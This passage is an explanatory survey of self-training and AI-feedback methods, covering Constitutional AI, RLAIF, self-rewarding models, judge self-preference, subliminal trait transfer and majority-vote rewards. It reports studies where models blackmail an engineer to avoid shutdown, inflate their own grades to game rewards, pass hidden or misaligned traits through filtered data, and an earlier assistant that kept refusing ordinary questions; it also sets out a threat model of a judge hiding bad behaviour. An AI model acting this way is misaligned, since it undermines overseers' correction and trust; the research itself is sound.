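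Results also depend on the amount of new data in each round. *Spend Wisely* (2025) found that when this amount was fixed, models improved at first and then declined, even though a reward model filtered the data. Increasing the amount each round usually gave steadier gains, though some of these runs also declined after very long training. Even so, *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a filtered subset worked better than training on all the generated data, and sometimes better than training on the full human-written set.

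### Traits that pass through a filter

A filter can remove only what it tests for. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a student on about 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction, and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student may answer "cat" far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

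Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) write in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way. The effect is most consistent when both come from the same base model. They cite one 2026 study in which a trait passed between different models when the teacher's replies covered a broad range of subjects.

Hu and colleagues' analysis suggests why it matters that the student and teacher share a base model. They prove that the original model predicts the teacher's replies better with the instruction the teacher received than with any other. A student that starts from the same model can therefore learn to produce the teacher's numbers by changing as if it had received that instruction, which also changes its answers about animals. The instruction would make a different model produce different numbers, so a student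 built on that model may not pick up the preference when it learns the teacher's numbers.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Transfer was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. The effect also depended on the opening instructions. One student named the wolf in 50% of its replies when the instructions matched those used in training and in 13% when the researchers removed them, compared with 9% before training.

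Data may still carry a trait when the student shows no sign of it. Hu and colleagues built a method to find the instruction that best explains a dataset. It correctly identified the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 runs, and it also worked on data from which students had learned no preference. When the researchers trained only the weights that represent individual tokens, some of those students did acquire the preference, so the effect isn't limited to LoRA. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, conclude that the signal does not lie in the meaning of the text, so ordinary audits would miss it.

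In self-training, teacher and student always share a base model. In STaR, for example, each round trains a fresh copy of GPT-J on answers from a fine-tuned copy. Correct solutions could carry side effects of earlier rounds into the new copy, even though training restarts from the base model. This risk is still an inference from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave the teacher a trait, and Nief and colleagues' results suggest that it depends heavily on how the training is done.

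Choosing which answers to keep can also transmit a trait. Hu and colleagues describe Logit-Linear Selection, a method that takes existing preference data and keeps the examples that best agree with a model under a hidden instruction. They recovered the instruction from the selected examples by searching for it. A judge with an unnoticed preference could therefore pass it to a generator by selecting text that the judge didn't write.

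## Constitutional AI: a model's comparisons as training labels

Some requests, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, have no answer key. AI developers usually paid people to compare replies to these requests, then trained a reward model on their choices. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a language model's choices instead. The team worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They wrote a short list of principles, which they called a *constitution*, and had the model apply it.

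Anthropic's previous assistant was trained on labels from *crowdworkers*, people paid to do small tasks online, who had favoured evasive answers to harmful requests. As a result, it often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep refusing for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why.

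### Critique, revision and fine-tuning

The first stage starts with a model that human feedback has trained to be helpful but not harmless:

1. The model answers a request designed to provoke a harmful reply.
2. It criticises its answer according to one of 16 principles, drawn at random.
3. It rewrites the answer in light of the criticism.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has written four revisions, drawing a principle afresh each time.
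5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on all the revisions.

In the wifi example, the model first recommended a made-up hacking app. It then criticised its answer on the grounds that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and revised the answer to advise against it. The fine-tuning data also included the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests, to keep the new model useful.

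The critiques were often wrong. In one series about shoplifting, a revision already included the fact that stealing is illegal, but the next critique still recommended adding it. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. Small models produced better revisions when they wrote a critique first, but writing one made no noticeable difference for large models. A reward model trained on human labels rated each further revision as more harmless and less helpful, though Bai and colleagues warn that such scores become less reliable at high values.

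### From a choice between two answers to a reward

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request. Another model, usually one with only pretraining, reads the conversation, both answers and a randomly chosen principle, then chooses answer A or B. One principle asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The label records how strongly the model favours each option:

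label for A = P("A") / (P("A") + P("B"))

If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.42 and "B" 0.18, the label for A is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.18) = 0.7. A reward model, which Bai and colleagues call a preference model, learns to give A a 70% chance of beating B. Reinforcement learning then trains the generator to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This method is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), and the version with human labels is RLHF.

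People still supplied much of the material:

| Material | Source |
|---|---|
| Principles and worked examples | Researchers |
| Harmful requests | 42,496 from people, 140,335 from a model |
| Critiques and revisions | Model |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 from people |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 182,831 from a model |

The reward model was trained on both sets of comparisons together. Bai and colleagues also suggested updating it with new AI labels as the generator changed.

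### How well models recognised harmful answers

Bai and colleagues first tested whether models could pick the better of two answers. Models got well over 90% of an older set of 221 pairs right, so the team wrote 217 harder ones, including some in which a helpful and harmless answer should beat an evasive one. On the combined set, accuracy rose with model size. Reasoning step by step before choosing made the larger models significantly more accurate, and averaging over five samples of reasoning helped a little more. The largest model tested had 52 billion parameters, and the trend suggested that larger ones would rival a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons.

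*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a 2023 Google paper by Lee, Phatale and colleagues, reports a similar pattern. On pairs of summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with the human preference 62.7% of the time, a middle-sized one 73.8% and the largest 78.0%. Human raters had agreed with one another on 73 to 77% of such pairs, but the models' test was easier because Lee and colleagues kept only pairs where the human rater was confident.

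Step-by-step reasoning helped less here. With a short prompt, it raised the largest model's agreement with people by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points across summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. With detailed instructions, the gain was 0.6 points or less. The order of the answers also affected the models' choices, especially those of the smaller models, so Lee and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

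### What crowdworkers preferred

Crowdworkers tested the finished assistants by talking to two models at a time and choosing the better answer to each message. Bai and colleagues turned 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons into Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the gap between two ratings to predict how often one side wins.

Fine-tuning on revisions alone produced a model that was more harmless than the helpful-only assistant but less harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Reinforcement learning on the AI labels then made the model more harmless than either of those assistants, with little loss of helpfulness. Labels produced with step-by-step reasoning made it slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

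The comparison was not quite fair to the assistant trained on human labels. Crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer an explanation over an evasive reply when both were equally harmless. The human labels were collected earlier, when Anthropic asked only for the more harmless answer, and training on them had probably made that assistant evasive. Some of the constitutional model's advantage may therefore come from clearer instructions about what to reward, which human labellers could also have followed.

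### Harsh replies, stock phrases and overconfident labels

With too much reinforcement learning, the assistant became harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. When asked whether white people are superior, one version rejected the idea, then told the user that they were worthy exactly as they were. Bai and colleagues recognised this behaviour as overoptimisation.

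Bai and colleagues tried several remedies. They rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or overreactive answers, and found that using 16 principles gave more robust scores than using one. When the judging model answered without step-by-step reasoning, its probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and training on them as labels worked much better than rounding each to 0 or 1. When it reasoned step by step, it usually named its choice before giving the final answer, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues limited these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 because the assistant otherwise gave more extreme answers.

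Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives the score gap that matches a label p, which shows how strong this limit is:

s_A − s_B = log(p / (1 − p))

A label of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 4.6, and a label of 0.6 to a gap of 0.41. With β = 1 in the reweighting formula, these gaps multiply the odds of the preferred answer by 99 and 1.5 respectively. The limit therefore leaves the same answer preferred but reduces how strongly training favours it. Bai and colleagues also tried limits of 0.2 and 0.8, which helped only slightly. They judged most of these remedies by reading the outputs, so the evidence for them is informal.

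### Does model feedback amplify shared flaws?

*Model-driven feedback could amplify alignment failures*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, warns that training a model on its own feedback could strengthen its existing faults. Suppose 10% of a model's answers flatter the user, and the same model, when judging, prefers a flattering answer to a plain one 70% of the time. By the formula above, the reward for a flattering answer is 0.85 points higher. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of flattery by 5.4, which raises its share of answers to 38%. If the judge instead preferred the plain answer 70% of the time, the share would fall to 2%.

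The post cites earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a model's own labels could reduce accuracy, although larger scale and more varied data reduced the harm. Its worst case is a model that has long-term goals of its own and recognises when it is in training. With fewer people reading its outputs, such a model could hide bad behaviour more easily, and as a judge it could reward answers that pass its goals on to the generator. The post favours having models point out flaws and leaving the final judgement to people, though it accepts that experiments up to then had found more benefit than harm. Bai and colleagues shared part of this concern, warning that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to release models that people have not thoroughly tested and observed.

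Bai and colleagues replied that nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels, whereas anyone can read 16 principles, and a developer who dislikes the results can rewrite the principles. Human labels can also contain a consistent flaw, as the evasive assistant shows. Nor does a person check every answer in RLHF, since the generator trains against a reward model. But reading the principles does not reveal how a model applies them, and a model's stated reasons can be wrong, as in the critique that overlooked the word "illegal".

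Later work at Anthropic supports both sides. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking unethical actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They generated similar scenarios and trained on cases where Claude had not acted unethically. When a prompted language model selected the cases, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting them with Anthropic's reward model worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in these situations, which is the kind of shared flaw the post describes.

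The researchers also generated conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas, then had Claude rewrite each reply with the relevant part of the constitution in its context. A model trained on the rewritten replies misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% when they skipped the rewriting. A model can therefore correct some of its own faults if it has better guidance when revising than when first answering.

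Subliminal learning can also happen through a judge's choices. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, told a judge to love a certain animal and had it choose between lists of numbers written by a neutral copy of the same model. Training on the judge's choices generally made the copy favour that animal more, and reversing the choices made it favour the animal less. But the researchers subtracted a neutral judge's scores to isolate the bias, which ordinary training does not do.

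*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found the effect without that subtraction. Small models wrote numbers or made-up words, and a judge with a preference for one animal scored them. The preference transferred to the generator in 17 of 46 valid experiments, at the standard threshold for statistical significance. The effects were small, roughly a 7% change in the relative probability of two animals' names. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, which suggests an unrelated judge may be safer. Using one would not remove every shared flaw, since Iyengar found that several different judges often accept the same wrong answers.

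### RLAIF compared with human feedback and with imitation

Bai and colleagues had changed both the source of the labels and the instructions for producing them. Lee and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training otherwise similar models on AI labels (RLAIF) or human labels (RLHF) and asking people to rate the results. Raters preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, and the RLHF model's 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant. On requests likely to provoke harmful replies, 88% of the RLAIF model's answers were harmless, compared with 76% for the RLHF model and 64% for the starting model.

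The two methods made somewhat different mistakes. Some RLHF summaries included plausible but invented details, such as an age that the original text never gave, while some RLAIF summaries were less fluent. A blind test of 70 examples found no significant difference in quality. Combining human and AI labels did not improve on human labels alone.

Lee and colleagues also tried using the language model's scores directly, without training a reward model. The judge assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average:

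score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

They then rescale the result to between −1 and 1. This avoids relying on a reward model that goes out of date as the generator changes. For helpful conversation, the judge was exactly the same model as the starting generator, yet raters preferred the trained version 66% of the time.

AI feedback from a stronger model can also look more useful than it is. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) points out that popular open models were first trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers and then trained on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The second step often raised their win rate by more than 10 percentage points, but training the models only to imitate GPT-4's answers worked as well or better. This was true even though GPT-4 was also the evaluator, which should have favoured the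 models trained on its preferences. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback in these systems therefore came from replacing GPT-3.5 with a stronger model as the source of training data. This does not explain gains where the judge is no stronger than the generator, as in Lee and colleagues' last experiment.

### How Anthropic uses its constitution now

In late 2025, a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values that was not in its instructions. Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the document was part of Claude's training (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Anthropic published the full text in January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* explains that the earlier constitution was a list of separate principles, while the new one gives reasons, in the hope that Claude will apply them sensibly in unfamiliar situations. Claude uses the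 constitution to write training documents, conversations and answers, and to rank possible answers for training later models.

Askell, the constitution's main author, says on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026) that a model can receive the entire document, more than 20,000 words, along with a couple of answers during reinforcement learning. The model reasons about which answer fits the constitution better, and its choice supplies the reward. The 2022 method gave the judging model one short principle at a time. AI feedback is now also used for more than preference labels, and Lambert describes its use with rubrics for tasks that have no checkable answer.

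Some of the training doesn't use a judge's score. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut its blackmail rate in one test from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Askell argues that publishing the document helps outsiders tell whether bad behaviour was intended or a training mistake. But publication does not guarantee that the rewards follow the text, and Kutasov and colleagues list how to ensure that they do among the remaining problems.

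## Self-Rewarding Language Models: one model as writer and grader

In the experiments by Bai and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, the judge stayed frozen while the writer trained, even when both had started as the same model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University had one set of weights do both jobs, hoping that the judge would improve along with the writer. They used Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

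### Teaching a model to grade

The starting data was Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had written answers and ranked them. Fine-tuning on 3,200 top-ranked answers produced an ordinary assistant. The collection had no written grades, so the researchers asked this assistant to grade other human answers and explain its scores. They kept a grade only if the scores agreed with the human ranking. They also discarded some examples with the most common score, because the assistant gave so many answers a 4. They then trained the first self-rewarding model on the remaining 1,630 grading examples and the 3,200 answers together.

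The grading prompt builds up a score out of five, one point at a time:

1. The answer is relevant and gives some information.
2. It deals with a substantial part of the question.
3. It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
4. It is direct, comprehensive and well organised, and reads as an AI assistant's answer.
5. It suits the question exactly, shows expert knowledge and has no padding.

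The model writes a justification of up to 100 words before giving the total score. None of the points explicitly requires the answer to be correct. The ordinary assistant agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 26.6% with one that asked it to choose one of five descriptions of quality.

### Two rounds of self-feedback

Each round has five steps:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new requests in the style of eight examples.
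2. The current model writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model grades every answer three times and averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair. If their scores are equal, the researchers discard the pair.
5. DPO trains the current model on the pairs, which produces the next model.

Suppose the four answers have average grades of 4.33, 4.00, 3.67 and 3.33. DPO then raises the probability of the first relative to the last and does not use the two in between. The first model produced 3,964 pairs this way, and the second produced 6,942. Training on good answers alone did not help, so the method needed the rejected answers.

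The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 requests. In another test, MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers out of 10.

| | First model | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answer length, relative to first model | 1.00 | 1.42 | 2.34 |
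| MT-Bench: maths, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other subjects | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |

The final model's AlpacaEval score was higher than those of Claude 2 (17.19%) and one 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%). Some of the rise may come from longer answers, which judges tend to score higher. The researchers also did a blind comparison of answers to 50 requests, and the later models had a larger advantage over the ordinary assistant. This makes it less likely that the gain was only a quirk of GPT-4's judging, although people can favour long answers too.

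Most of the improvement in grading came before the self-feedback began. Adding the 1,630 grading examples raised agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-feedback then added 3.0 percentage points. The test used answers written by people, so it could not show whether the model had become too generous when grading its own answers.

Yuan and colleagues found no improvement in mathematics or logical reasoning when they divided the AlpacaEval requests by subject, and accuracy on GSM8K fell. They suggest that the Open Assistant requests contained too little reasoning, and that the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. The grading prompt may be another reason, because a clear, well-organised solution can earn most of the points even if its answer is wrong.

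### Where outside judgement came in

The loop depended on other judges at several stages. The researchers used human rankings to choose which grading examples the model learned from. Llama 2-Chat, which wrote the requests, had learned from more than a million human annotations. During DPO, Claude 2 compared the model's answers to 253 requests with its answers from 200 steps earlier, and the researchers used these comparisons to decide which version to keep. GPT-4 then scored the results.

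If the model had begun to exploit its own grading, Claude 2, as an outside judge, could have detected the decline and stopped training early. The experiment therefore shows that a model's own grades can supply useful training pairs, but not that the loop is safe to run unattended. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether reward hacking can occur in the loop. They expected the gains to level off eventually, as gains did within three rounds in Song and colleagues' tests. The two rounds here added 5.4 and 5.1 percentage points on AlpacaEval, but two rounds are too few to show when the gains would level off.

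### Measuring self-preference

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question, without being told which model wrote each one. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the eight judges together also ranked them first 69.3% of the time.

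To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

If the other seven judges put an answer fourth on average and its own model puts it second, the bias is +2. All eight models had a positive bias, with an average of 1.22 places. The researchers also calculated a score bias, which makes the same comparison with scores out of 5, and the share of competing answers that each model ranked below its own. These are the results for four of the judges:

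| Judge | Rank bias | Score bias | Own answers' win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

Whether a model appears to favor its own answers can depend on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than other judges did but ranked them far higher, which can happen if it gives every answer low scores. Qwen usually ranked its own answers below the competing ones, but still higher than the other judges ranked them.

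Rank bias also has an upper limit. The other judges ranked Opus's answers about 2.0 on average, so its bias of 0.97 was close to the highest it could have been. Rank bias also doesn't establish which judges are right, since a model could be correct about an answer that the other seven underrate. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when Ansari and colleagues reported their results.

Hiding the models' names does little to prevent the bias. On the 200 questions tested both ways, the average bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Removing the scoring criteria did not reduce it either. The judges were probably responding to style, formatting or habits of reasoning that they share with the answers.

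Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, took a different approach. They had 20 models answer 100 requests, then had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, once in each order, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own both times. They subtracted a baseline from pairs of other models' answers:

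self-preference = share of pairs where the model picks its own answer twice − share where it picks one designated answer from another model twice

LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer twice in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, so its self-preference was 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers. It picked them twice in 19.3% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42.2%, so its self-preference was −22.9 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias.

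Most of the models that judged well were still biased for or against their own answers. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the difference in quality was large. Of these, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured others' answers by more than 8 points, and three fell in between. In four of the most biased models, the bias fell by 31.5% on average when the judge compared answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took a majority vote. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes increased the bias.

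Yang and colleagues intended the baseline to remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, but it can only partly do so. The designated answer in each baseline pair is arbitrary, so it is as likely to be the shorter one as the longer, and on average it wins at most half the time. A judge that both prefers and writes long answers can pick its own much more often than that, which would look like self-preference even if the judge treated all long answers alike. The definition of equal quality also depends on two models' scores, although human experts agreed with it on 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases.

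Raw score differences are even less reliable as evidence of self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the gap between ten judges' scores for their own answers and for other answers ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for a small Qwen model. The apparent self-preference disappeared when the experiment controlled for other differences. The evidence therefore doesn't support applying one fixed correction to every judge.

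The danger for Yuan and colleagues' model is that it may prefer some of its own habits to others. If it gives higher grades to the longest of its four answers, DPO will make the next model's answers longer, and the next model may have the same preference. A uniform bonus for its own work would not have harmed the model, because it wrote all four candidates and their ranking would have stayed the same.

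### When the grade itself is the reward

Inflated grades do more damage when training maximises the grade directly. Africa and Ting (2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* *Wireheading* means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task the reward is meant to encourage. The term comes from 1950s experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes.

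The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. The researchers checked the first two tasks against the right answers. They scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference version. Training ran for 500 rounds under three conditions:

- **Control.** The model wrote an answer, and the external score was its reward.
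- **Honest.** The model also graded its answer from 0 to 1, but the reward was still the external score.
- **Self-grade.** The model's own grade was the reward.

In the last two conditions, the reward reinforced both the answer and its grade, so a model could learn to write a higher number without changing its answers. Africa and Ting prove that this is the best strategy if the top grade is always available. If honest work earns at most r on a scale from 0 to 1, each honest step loses at least 1 − r compared with reporting a 1, and no later advantage makes up for the loss.

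Llama's summaries followed this prediction closely. With self-grading, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. *Grade inflation* is the average self-grade minus the average external score. For summaries, it was about 0.92 with self-grading and 0.55 in the honest condition. For film reviews, it was only about 0.20, even with self-grading. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn the task and exploit the grade at the same time.

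The comparison between the self-grade and honest conditions is the most informative, because the prompts were identical and only the source of the reward differed. The 0.55 in the honest condition is harder to interpret. Africa and Ting attribute it to overconfidence, but a good summary can get a low ROUGE score because it uses different words from the reference, so some of the high self-grades may have been fair.

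Yuan and colleagues' method avoids the most direct version of this problem. DPO trained their model on answers, never on the grades it had just given. A model that gave every answer a 5 would also have produced no preference pairs. But their model could still learn to write answers that its own grading overrates.

### Sixty runs with a self-chosen reward

In an exploratory experiment, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) removed the grading criteria as well. Zhong calls it "mostly a toy project" and did not test most of the design choices separately. Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, including questions about its feelings, AI risk and moral dilemmas. After each answer, it named a reward from 0 to 9. In half of the 60 runs, Zhong told the model when requesting the rating that it was in training and could use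 the chance to shape itself. In the other half, Zhong asked only what reward the answer deserved.

The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each answer's reward with the average for 16 answers to the same prompt. The reward for the rating depended only on whether it was a valid number, so nothing directly encouraged higher ratings. The model already tended to give high ratings before training. When Zhong asked the untrained model to grade 248 of its answers, it gave a single number for 71 of them, and 42 of those numbers were 9s.

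All 60 runs ended somewhat differently, even though they started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Some of the trained models wrote about bliss or love for the universe, one wrote statements of loyalty to the Party, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. One described its answer as a complete draft worth a "full Band 10/10", a clear case of reward hacking. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen, while trained versions gave various identities, including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China.

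Comparing answers within each group probably amplified small accidents of sampling. If 15 answers receive a 9 and one receives a 5, the average is 8.75, so the 15 are slightly above average and the other is far below it. Training then discourages whatever set that answer apart. It also changes the weights that produce the next ratings, so an early accident can affect later judgements.

Many of the trained models said that they had feelings or were conscious, which the untrained model always denied. But many had also learned to answer yes to any question, so these statements are poor evidence about what the models experience. The experiment shows that repeated runs with a self-chosen reward can lead to different results. It used only one small model and didn't test the parts of the set-up separately, so it can't show which part caused the divergence.

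### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation for the success of self-rewarding training. In their analysis, the model writes no grades. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it:

s = log old(y)

Putting this reward into the reweighting formula shows what one ideal round does:

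new(y) ∝ old(y) × exp(log old(y) / β) = old(y)^(1 + 1/β)

This has the same form as lowering the temperature over whole answers. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20%, and β is 1. One round squares the probabilities and rescales them to 66, 24 and 11%. A second round gives 87, 11 and 2%, and after a third the first answer has 98%. This is sharpening, because the first answer gains probability whether it is right or wrong.

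The theorem deals with real rounds of training, which use a limited number of sampled answers. It bounds the share of questions on which the final model still gives its own favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less:

share ≲ 1 / (γ × δ × √n) × [ 1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2) ]

The sign ≲ means that the bound leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. The other symbols are:

- n is the number of answer pairs in each round, and T is the number of rounds.
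- κ measures how unsure the starting model is. For each question, take 1 divided by the probability of its favourite answer, then average over questions.
- c is the lowest probability that any model in the series, including the first, gives its favourite answer to any question.
- γ is the smallest gap between the log-probabilities of a favourite answer and the runner-up.

The theorem assumes that c and γ stay above zero, that the KL penalty is small (β no larger than about 1/√n), and that the model can represent the best solution in each round. Fu and colleagues emphasise the second term in the brackets, which shrinks exponentially as T grows, and conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model.

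The definitions weaken that conclusion. Since c also covers the starting model, the average κ cannot exceed 1/c. The first term in the brackets is therefore at least as large as the second, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. If the starting model is very unsure, c is small and the bound stays high however long training continues.

Long answers make the bound looser still. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.000027. With the 3,964 pairs from Yuan and colleagues' first round, the first term alone then puts the limit at about 3, before dividing by γ and δ. Since a share can't exceed 1, this limit rules nothing out.

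Fu and colleagues write that their theory agrees with Yuan and colleagues' results, but the two methods use different rewards. Yuan and colleagues' model graded answers against written criteria, so a likely answer could receive a low grade. They also trained on only the best and worst of four answers, while the theorem assumes a method that fits the exact difference in log-probability between two sampled answers. The second round brought almost as large a gain as the first, so the results show no clear exponential levelling-off.

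The theorem does not cover the other two experiments, because both used a number the model wrote as the reward. Llama gave near-perfect grades to summaries that scored poorly, which shows that such a reward can become completely unrelated to the quality of the answer. Zhong's runs are closer to the theory in one respect, since most of the trained models gave largely consistent answers to different questions. But they were consistent about 60 different things, and a guarantee that a model will grow confident in the answer it favours is no reason to expect that answer to be true.

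## Majority vote and confidence as rewards

The reward that Fu and colleagues analysed is the log-probability that the model gives its own answer, so it needs no grade. Several methods from 2025 also use rewards that need no grade from the model, and train on mathematics problems without an answer key. One rewards an answer for agreeing with most of the model's other answers to the same question. Others reward a high probability for the answer as a whole, or low *entropy*, which means that the model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens. All of these methods are based on the assumption that a model is more often right when it is consistent or confident.

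### The majority-vote algorithm

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, repeat four steps:

1. The model writes 32 answers to each of 16 questions.
2. A program extracts the final result from each answer and finds the most common result for each question. Answers with no readable result don't count in the vote.
3. An answer gets a reward of 1 if its result matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.
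4. One reinforcement-learning update makes the rewarded answers more probable. The updated model supplies the votes in the next round.

Majority vote works as a reward when the vote is more accurate than a single answer, which is one form of generation-verification gap. If a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its attempts and its wrong answers are scattered over many different values, the most common answer will nearly always be right.

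Many of the rewards can be correct even when the vote is wrong. For example, 10 of 32 answers might share a wrong result, while 3 have the right one and 19 have various other wrong results. Those 19 correctly get a reward of 0, so 59% of the rewards are correct. The update still makes the popular mistake more likely and the right result less likely.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same reward in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning) to train models on the test questions themselves, without the answers. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On AMC, an easier competition, it rose from 35.6% to 68.1%. Some other models gained less or got worse. On AIME 2024, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0%, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B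 fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

### Early gains, then the same answer to every question

Shafayat and colleagues compared majority-vote training with training on true answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older AIME problems, and 17,398 harder competition problems from DAPO. They tested the resulting models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

With the first two collections, rewarding majority-vote answers worked roughly as well as rewarding true answers, and about doubled the starting model's accuracy. With DAPO, the two methods improved accuracy at a similar rate at first. Accuracy with majority vote then peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that true answers eventually produced, and collapsed. It also collapsed when training on MATH continued for more than two passes through the data, and when a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, was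 trained on DAPO.

After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered every question with a few random tokens and the result "1". When Shafayat and colleagues asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then 1. The right answer is 8. The reward and the KL divergence from the starting model had both risen sharply just as accuracy fell.

### Why constant agreement is an optimum

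For any one question, the average reward is simply the share of answers that agree with the most common result:

average reward = (number of answers with the most common result) / (number of answers)

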